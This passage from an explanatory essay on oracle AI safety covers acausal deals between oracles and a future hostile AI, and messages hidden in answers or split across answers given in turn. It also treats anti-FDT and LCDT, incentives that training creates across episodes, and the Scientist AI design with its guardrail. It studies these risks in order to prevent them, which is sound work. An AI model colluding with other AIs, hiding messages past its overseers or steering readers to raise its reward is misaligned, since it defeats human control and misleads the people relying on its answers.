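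An AI that takes control after six months can then influence only about 1.5% of the year's reward. If the message makes the forecasts less accurate in the first half of the year, the AI must raise the score in the second half by more than 64 times the loss to make up for it. Armstrong adds that even a small risk of shutdown would outweigh so small a reward. But the risk deters the oracle only if taking the deal increases it, perhaps because the AI has to tamper with the oracle's data feed to deliver the reward. If the AI is going to take over regardless, an erased message doesn't change the chance of a shutdown, and a message hidden in the last few digits barely reduces the oracle's accuracy.

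Developers with some control over future AI systems could also make them purely forward-looking, so that they never reward favours done in another world. This would keep the chain from starting, but it requires control over systems that are assumed to have turned hostile.

### Which steps are speculative

The inequality follows from assumed rewards, and those depend on there being an answer that would lead people, before another oracle's question resolves, to build an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Nobody has shown that such an answer exists, and there is certainly none among three-digit numbers.

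The AI must also reward the right oracle. To arrange this, the first oracle has to design a system that reliably pursues a goal the oracle chooses, which human developers have found very hard. The oracles must also be able to predict each other. In Armstrong's game they know each other's code, but competing companies keep their code secret. The chain from the future also assumes that an AI that has already taken over will honour a bargain from which it can no longer benefit.

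Oracles also may not reason acausally at all. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal reasoning by default, but note that a clever acausal oracle would behave like a causal one during training. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that the usual form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on the results of its individual actions, rewards defection in prisoner's dilemmas and refusal in counterfactual muggings. Selecting between whole models could instead favour collusion. The commenter therefore expects current methods to produce systems that don't collude, if their training includes similar situations with other agents.

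cousin_it concluded that oracles able to give long answers are too dangerous to use. Wei Dai thought this too categorical, since they might still be the best option available, depending on how likely the various conditions are. Armstrong likewise says that such oracles wouldn't automatically try to create a hostile AI.

The deals seem unlikely for any oracle that developers could build soon. But a low probability gives less protection than it appears to, because an oracle that loses nothing by including a harmful message needs only a tiny chance of reward to have a reason to include it. It is safer to restrict the format of the answers, so that the oracle can't include the message or would lose something by doing so, than to rely on the oracle finding the deal implausible.

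### The anti-FDT rule

Armstrong's earlier idea for preventing acausal deals was to change what an agent values. In *Acausal trade barriers*, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each can make one of the items it wants or ten of the items the other wants. If both reason acausally, they make ten for each other. Armstrong subtracts from each AI's score the score it would have expected if it had never been switched on. The staple AI can't tell whether the paperclip AI exists, so it would have made the ten paperclips anyway. Cooperating is therefore worth 0 to the paperclip AI, while making its own paperclip is still worth 1. The same reasoning applies to the staple AI, so both stop cooperating.

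This fails for oracles because the future AI can probably see what each oracle did. It would not reward an oracle that was never switched on, so the subtraction doesn't reduce the reward.

His later proposal changes how the oracle reasons. He calls it *anti-FDT*, after the initials of functional decision theory. It needs a default answer, ∅, such as a blank page, and has two steps:

1. The oracle supposes that its decision procedure gives ∅ everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it, and works out how everyone else would then behave. This is how functional decision theory would evaluate ∅.
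2. The oracle holds that behaviour fixed and chooses the answer with the best causal effects, as if the choice had no connection with the first step.

If B(∅) stands for how the others behave in the first step, the rule chooses the answer a that maximises 𝔼(R(a) | B(∅)).

In the two-oracle game, suppose the first oracle uses this rule and the second follows functional decision theory. If the first oracle gave a blank answer, the second would get nothing in return for y, so it would give x. Taking that x as fixed, the first oracle expects a reward of 1 for x and 0 for y, so it gives x. The second oracle can predict this, so it gives x too. The offer of a deal has no effect because the first oracle never considers how the second would respond to its acceptance.

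In the first step, the oracle imagines that a calculation has a result it may not have. A commenter compared this to running a detailed simulation of the world in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7, and all the simulated mathematics books list it as 7 too. The idea makes intuitive sense, but it is hard to define exactly what counts as the same calculation, and the oracle would have to find every copy and prediction of itself.

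Other agents could also exploit the rule. If the second oracle gives y no matter what, or in response to a blank answer, the first oracle's second step recommends y. The second oracle therefore gains by pretending that its y is inevitable, even though it has no real interest in giving y to an oracle that leaves its page blank. A kidnapper might similarly pretend to have no choice about killing the hostages. Armstrong says that the rule has to recognise such pretences. It also has to recognise when some earlier agent built the second oracle to say nothing but y, and in that case apply the first step to the earlier agent's decision. Functional decision theory faces a harder version of this problem because it must reject extortion but accept fair trades, whereas anti-FDT treats both as if they weren't happening.

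Armstrong warns that his rule makes the oracle assume the others will respond to ∅, when they will really respond to its actual answer. He notes that this makes no difference in the two-oracle game. But if one player wants to match the other's move and the second wants to differ, an oracle playing against a copy of itself would do the opposite of its default. In coordination games against a copy, it would repeat its default. The x and y game is a coordination problem, so the choice of default matters a great deal. If the default is y, the first step would predict y from the other oracle, and the second would recommend y in reply.

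Armstrong also says that anti-FDT is not a good decision theory. An agent using it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, so it would want its successors to use a different theory. Developers would have to make sure that neither training nor the oracle itself removed anti-FDT. The oracle must also know which oracle it is, because otherwise it has the same reason as a causal oracle to choose whatever suits all its copies. Armstrong suggests telling it to behave as the oracle in this particular box, even if it isn't. A commenter replied that whoever simulates the oracle could include the same instruction.

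*Open Problems with Myopia* cites the rule in its search for a "dumb decision theory" that would never make such deals. An agent using this theory would defect against its copies, cheat on acausal bargains, never doubt which agent it is, refuse counterfactual muggings, and never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because it does worse than its rivals in many situations, which gives an agent a reason to replace it. One commenter thought that building such an agent would be about as hard as giving an AI the right goals.

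*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* modifies causal decision theory so that the agent doesn't try to influence other agents. An oracle that uses this theory should ignore a future AI's promise of payment, because the payment depends on another agent's response to its answer. But a critic pointed out that a hostile agent could run a thousand copies of the oracle and have a simple program reward a particular answer. The program hardly counts as an agent, so the oracle would take its rewards into account.

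### Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers and earns its reward after people have read and used its choice. A single answer is too short to describe a hostile AI, but several oracles could each supply part of the description.

Suppose that the answers z₁ and z₂ together would lead people to build an AI that gives both oracles the highest possible reward. The second oracle sees the first's answer before choosing its own. If the first has given z₁, the second can give z₂ and get the reward. The first oracle can foresee this, so it gives z₁. Both oracles are reasoning causally, since the first answer causes the second and the second leads people to build the AI, so P5 does not prevent this.

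The same argument works for any number of oracles. The last one completes the message because it gains by doing so, the one before it can count on that, and so on back to the first. If each answer carries five bits, 200 answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph. A megabyte of program code would take about 1.6 million answers. The AI must appear before any of the oracles' episodes ends, which limits how long the sequence can be.

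Counterfactual oracles don't have this particular problem. People build the AI only if they read the answers, and a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for an answer that people have read. Two of these oracles can still help each other if their answers are erased on different occasions, but neither gains from an AI that people build because they read its own answer.

If low-bandwidth oracles answer at the same time and in isolation, causal reasoning works again. Each takes the others' answers as fixed, and as long as it expects them to be honest, contributing one fragment of a message gains it nothing. Armstrong's conclusions about groups of oracles are as follows:

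| Oracles | All causal | Causal and functional | All functional | All but one anti-FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Seems safe | Could be dangerous | Could be dangerous | Seems safe |
| Low-bandwidth, answering simultaneously | Seems safe | Could be dangerous | Could be dangerous | Seems safe |
| Low-bandwidth, answering in turn | Could be dangerous | Could be dangerous | Could be dangerous | Could be dangerous |

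Operators can isolate their own oracles from one another, but it is harder to isolate earlier oracles from later ones. People act on one answer before they ask for the next, and a later oracle that knows what they did may be able to work out what the earlier one told them.

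## Whether training produces a predictor with no stake in its effects

Developers cannot directly give an oracle the aim of maximising its reward. They adjust a network's parameters until its answers score well, and networks with different aims can score equally well. P6 is the assumption that training nevertheless produces the intended objective, and P4 is the assumption that this objective covers only the present episode.

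### Counterfactual oversight

Wei Dai restates the counterfactual oracle as supervised learning, in which a system learns to match labels that people or machines produce without influence from its answers. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, and an erasure means that the random device has picked the current episode for training.

Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight selects its training cases in the same way. His Arbital post compares it with the usual practice of collecting labelled data, training a system and then releasing it. That can go wrong if the world changes after the data were collected, or if the system learns a coincidence that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, an oracle trained on a decade without a banking crisis might learn that large banks never fail. Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling a small random sample of the cases the system handles after release.

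The system answers before the choice is made and cannot predict it, so it cannot tell which cases will be used for training and behave well only in those. Its average error on erased questions is a fair estimate of what its error would have been on the rest if the device had erased those too.

The guarantee holds only on average, and it takes time to have any effect. Suppose a new kind of question leads the oracle to write harmful answers, and the device erases 1% of answers. On average, people will read 99 harmful answers before the device erases one. Training can then correct the fault, but only if the grader counts the erased answer as an error. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it adjusts to a change. Christiano thinks strict randomisation would be excessive for most purposes. He values it mainly as evidence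 that a robust solution exists with reasonable overhead.

### Zero reward and skipped episodes

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, an answer that people read earns zero reward. In the machine-learning version, the system doesn't learn from episodes in which people read its answer. An ideal reward-maximiser would choose the same answers either way, but a system that is still learning may not.

A common method of reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to R − b, where R is its reward and b is the average reward so far. Suppose a good answer earns 0.9 if it is erased and a poor one earns 0.5. If answers that people read count as zeros, b is below 0.01, so a poor answer that happens to be erased becomes much more likely, and a good answer that people read becomes slightly less likely. These effects cancel over many episodes, because erasure doesn't depend on the answer,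 but until then the updates depend mostly on which answers happened to be erased. If training skips the episodes in which people read the answer, b settles between 0.5 and 0.9, so good answers become more likely and poor ones less likely from the start.

With a score that only gives penalties, zero is the best possible result, so counting it would reinforce whatever people happened to read.

However, if training skips the episodes in which people read the answer, the system gets no information about what those episodes are worth. Its aims in them then depend on how it generalises from the other episodes. If the skipped episodes were scored zero instead, a system that plans ahead could learn that it gains nothing when people read its answer.

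### Learning rules that reach across episodes

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Let L be the error in one episode, θ the parameters, and s the situation in which the question arises, which earlier answers may have helped to create. The full effect of the parameters on the error is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂s)(ds/dθ).

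The term ∂L/∂θ is the parameters' effect on the loss through the present answer, and the remaining product is their effect through earlier answers. Gradient descent on single episodes calculates only ∂L/∂θ, because it treats the question and the label as fixed. If a change to the network makes today's answer worse in order to make tomorrow's question easier, training reverses the change because of today's worse answer and doesn't reinforce it for making tomorrow's question easier.

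A commenter called Ofer, replying to Dai, described a learning rule that uses only the result of the present episode, yet in the long run favours models that arrange to succeed in later ones. The rule replaces all the model's parameters with random ones whenever it fails in an episode, and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds.

Suppose an oracle is replaced by a random draw whenever it fails. An honest oracle that succeeds in 90% of episodes lasts 10 episodes on average, while one that succeeds in 99% by using its answers to get people to ask easier questions lasts 100. Even if random draws produce the honest oracle ten times as often, each is in use half the time. Applying the replacement rule only to the 1% of episodes that are erased doesn't help, because the oracles then last 1,000 and 10,000 episodes, and people read the steering oracle's answers between erasures.

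Ofer first thought this argument covered ordinary training, then agreed that it doesn't apply to gradient descent, though it may apply to evolutionary methods. Another participant suggested examining any learning rule by asking whether a policy with a given property is more likely to emerge from it. Under Ofer's rule, a policy that secures later successes is clearly more likely to emerge, because only successful policies last. The participant said that most common methods are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly, but knew of no mechanical test for this.

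Evan Hubinger distinguished two ways in which training could violate P4. First, the training rule could reward the wrong thing by selecting for performance across episodes. Second, ordinary training could produce a system that cares about later episodes because such systems are easier to find. For example, an agent that learns to plan over many steps within an episode might keep planning past its end. Dai replied that an oracle trained on single answers has no steps to plan over, and that gradient descent should keep reducing any concern for the future that makes its current answers less accurate.

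Dai's reply is convincing when an oracle would have to give up score in the present episode to influence later ones. It doesn't cover a preference about later episodes that the oracle can act on without losing score, such as by choosing between two wordings that score the same. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle that uses future effects only to break ties, but think training is unlikely to produce one.

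An oracle that adds up its results over all its predictions has a stake in what people ask it later. If it maximises total accuracy, it would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and if it minimises total error, it would do best if people stopped asking. If its answers in training affect neither the later questions nor their outcomes, an oracle with either goal scores as well in training as one that optimises only its answer to the present question.

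### Tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments on this concern. It calls an incentive *hidden* if a system would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and experience, although doing so would improve its performance. The experiments tested whether changing the learning method, while keeping the reward the same, could reveal such an incentive.

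One test asks a system to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no random variation in the next round and can be predicted perfectly. The inaccurate forecast increases the current round's squared error by at least 0.25 on average, but reduces the error in the next round.

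The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds 0.5 to its reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from its reward in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to ignore all later rewards, so it should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperated failed the test.

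Systems that learned by ordinary methods almost always passed both tests. They often failed when *population-based training* was added and the population was large. This method runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because selection happened more often.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested each with a method that had only one of the relevant features. One explanation is that selection depends on how learners perform over several rounds. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over an interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

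The other explanation is correlation, which doesn't require selection between learners. The experiment used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, again with later rewards ignored. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly cooperates for a while usually gets 0 when it cooperates, and one that mostly defects usually gets −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation can therefore look about as good as defection, although defecting would have earned more in every round. This resembles the reasoning of an agent that treats its present choice as evidence about its predecessor's, but the Q-learning agent only averages its rewards and does not reason about predecessors.

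These were tiny systems in environments that the researchers had built to include the incentive, so the results don't show how often it would matter in practice. But they do show that setting a system to value only the present reward doesn't guarantee P4. The same problem can also arise with a counterfactual oracle, because the answers people read last month help shape the events that this month's erased questions are about.

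One proposed remedy is *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment so that each learner inherits the effects of another's actions. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a weak system may pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

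People can select this way without any special algorithm. Suppose a company gives each of twenty versions of an oracle to a different group of clients for a month, then keeps the version with the lowest error on erased questions. A version whose published answers led its clients to ask easier questions would have an advantage, even though gradient descent had trained every version on single episodes. Testing all the versions on the same past questions would remove that advantage. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update also involved selecting between versions by their effects on people.

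### What past questions leave undecided

Training a forecaster only on past events, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes, never rewards it for steering outcomes. But the training data also contains no examples of what to do when people will read the forecast. Hudson and Treutlein point out that several policies fit the same past data and behave differently only after release.

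Suppose a strike is 60% likely if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing a forecast of q prompts new talks, which change the probability to 0.5q + 0.2. The table shows three policies that a system might have learned from past strikes. All three give the same answers on those strikes.

| Learned policy | Report | Expected squared error if people read it | Expected squared error if it is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
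| Give the probability if nobody reads the forecast | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Give a probability that stays correct once people read it | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Minimise the expected error after publication | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Random erasures would help to choose between these policies in a way that more data about past strikes would not, because the device hides forecasts that people would otherwise have read. The erasures favour the report of 0.6, whereas grading the answers that people read would favour the report of 0.

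Past data also don't settle whether an oracle aims to give the best forecast available at the time or aims for its forecast to turn out right. These goals lead to different behavior only if the oracle can influence the event after forecasting it. An oracle with the second goal would then do so, but it can't influence the events in past data because they have already been resolved.

Hudson and Treutlein argue that training may favour a policy that simply reports its probability estimates over one that chooses reports to maximise its score. Both policies have to estimate probabilities, but the second must also work out which report would score best. This extra calculation never improves the score on past events, so training may favour the simpler policy. The argument is plausible, but it depends on which networks are easy to find, so it doesn't guarantee that outcome.

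### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues defend training on a fixed record in detail. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from starting with initial beliefs, the *prior*, and updating them correctly on all the data.

The main requirement is *consequence-invariant training*. The training objective, the parameter updates and the choice between versions must not reward or penalise a predictor for what would happen if people used its answers. Developers may later record what did happen, but only as ordinary data for a new round of training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. Training that never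 scores a prediction by the effects of publishing it gives the predictor no reason to make its own predictions come true in this way.

The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of publishing its own answers when asked, so it needs evidence about how people respond to predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest including small artificial cases in which a prediction affects the result. They also assume that the same causes operate in the future as in the past, so how investors responded to earlier forecasts is evidence of how they will respond to new ones.

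The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step right or left each day. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-confirming, so a predictor could move the number to 5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

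Left and right differ only in their labels in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at position 3 must forecast 25% at position −3. Moving the number to +5 would require forecasting 75% at both positions, which such a predictor cannot do.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has limits. A predictor that always pushes the number back towards zero controls the outcome but still satisfies the symmetry. Symmetry also doesn't prevent a predictor from favouring one outcome over another when the prior does not treat them as interchangeable. They require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors. Training does not favour a predictor that steers towards +5 over one that steers towards −5, but it could still produce either by accident. They add that outsiders would find it difficult to verify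 from a system's behaviour that its training met the requirement.

### Claims and facts

A system trained to continue human text may learn to imitate the people who wrote it, including those trying to persuade someone. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by labelling measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and almost everything else as *communication acts*. A communication act records that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not record the claim as a fact.

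The truth of such a claim becomes a separate, unobserved variable that the system must consider whenever it explains why somebody made the claim. A user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, instead of how people would usually answer.

This addresses P6 by removing one source of unwanted aims, but it depends on the predictor learning the intended meaning of "true". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because a single fact can explain many statements. If a drug works, that helps explain trial reports, patients' accounts and doctors' advice in several languages. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and contradictory claims. Widely repeated errors are a difficult case because they can also explain many statements.

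The paper specifies what the labelling process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. The proposed predictor would not start from an existing language model, so evidence about current chatbots applies to it only indirectly. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model with their data and objective as a possible early comparison.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

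Even with the right objective, training might produce an imperfect predictor that is dangerous. The design therefore adds a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor itself to compare the probability of a specified harm if the system releases each answer with the probability if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount, the system withholds it. An increase from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

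Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm too far, compared with never answering. They judge this by the ideal posterior. Their central theorem is

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

and it holds at every stage of training. To define R, they sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most by which training can multiply that proportion within a band.

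The theorem follows because training multiplies the proportion of dangerous predictors in each band by at most C, so the proportion afterwards is at most C × R. The average over all the bands can't be higher. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion instead, the limit is 1 and the theorem provides no protection. How much it protects therefore depends on C and R, and no one can calculate either directly.

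Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before the specified harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the proportion that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

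If the mistakes aren't independent, however, the example gives little reason to expect a tiny R. If one predictor in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 mistakes, the proportion is at least one in a million. For example, a predictor might have learned from past data that publishing an answer never changes anything. The guardrail's two estimates would then always be equal, and it would approve every answer.

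The design partly defends against this by requiring training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a predictor with this flaw should have a noticeably higher error. But the bound depends on dangerous predictors being rare in every error band, including the higher ones. The paper acknowledges that its argument for rarity weakens if harmful mistakes barely affect the training objective.

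C could be large for a similar reason. Consequence-invariant training might favour a property, such as simplicity, that dangerous predictors happen to share, even though it doesn't search for those predictors. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing predictors with equal training error to see whether quantities that training responds to, such as gradients, also predict dangerous behaviour. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it, particularly because random networks almost never have the low error of a trained one and so are hard to sample at that level.

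The theorem covers only dangers that arise within a single predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, and interactions between several such predictors. It also assumes that the data and the prior are neutral, and the safety case depends on the ideal posterior itself being safe with the guardrail in place.

Christiano's argument about simulated worlds applies to that last assumption too, because the suggested prior also favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the posterior gave substantial probability to a malicious agent, it would also give a high probability to the harm that agent might cause, and the guardrail would withhold the answer. This reply works if the agent is only part of the world that a hypothesis describes, but it doesn't clearly work if the agent also controls what the hypothesis predicts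 about harm, since the agent could then make the harm look unlikely. The resulting predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem, because danger is measured there by the same posterior.

### Who chooses between self-confirming predictions

Even if a predictor has no stake in its effects, there may be several answers that would each come true if published. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, chooses between them. It searches for a prediction that the predictor would still make after taking that prediction's publication into account. If there is none, the scaffold can choose one that comes close.

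The permitted criteria include the training objective, accuracy on fixed data, how closely a prediction confirms itself, and the predicted probability of harm. Of these, only the predicted probability of harm can distinguish between two exactly self-confirming answers from the same predictor. The training objective and accuracy on fixed data evaluate the predictor as a whole, and both answers confirm themselves equally well. In the bank-run example, the choice among forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% therefore depends on predicted harm. If the designers have listed bank failures as a harm, the scaffold publishes 10% and the bank probably survives.

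The scaffold is steering readers here, since it chooses the answer for its effect on them. This need not be manipulation if the scaffold's rule is public and serves readers' interests. Bengio and colleagues openly give the scaffold this role and claim only that the predictor doesn't aim to influence readers. The advantage is that people can inspect and change a written rule, whereas they might never discover a preference hidden in a network's parameters.

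But someone still has to write the rule, and Hudson and Treutlein observed in 2023 that asking an oracle to choose the better of two self-confirming predictions brings back the problem of specifying what is good. A list of harms is easier to write than a complete account of what is good, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose either of two election forecasts would cause the candidate it favours to win. The list probably wouldn't include either victory, so the result would depend on the designers' rule for breaking ties, which an audit could reveal but not make neutral.

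Hudson and Treutlein suggest that people's own choices may limit the danger. If a forecast describes an action that would turn out badly for the people taking it, they can refuse, and the forecast will be wrong. Self-confirming forecasts will therefore tend to describe outcomes that look acceptable to the people who bring them about. Bank runs are an exception, because each depositor may be right to withdraw money once the others are expected to.

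The guardrail can prevent some harm that a counterfactual oracle would cause through indifference. In an earlier example, publishing a company's 70% chance of survival led its lenders to withdraw their loans. If the company's failure is on the list of harms, the guardrail compares publishing with silence and withholds the forecast. This helps only if silence is safer, which Bengio and colleagues assume. Silence would not be safer in the valley where residents take a missing flood forecast as a warning and leave their homes.
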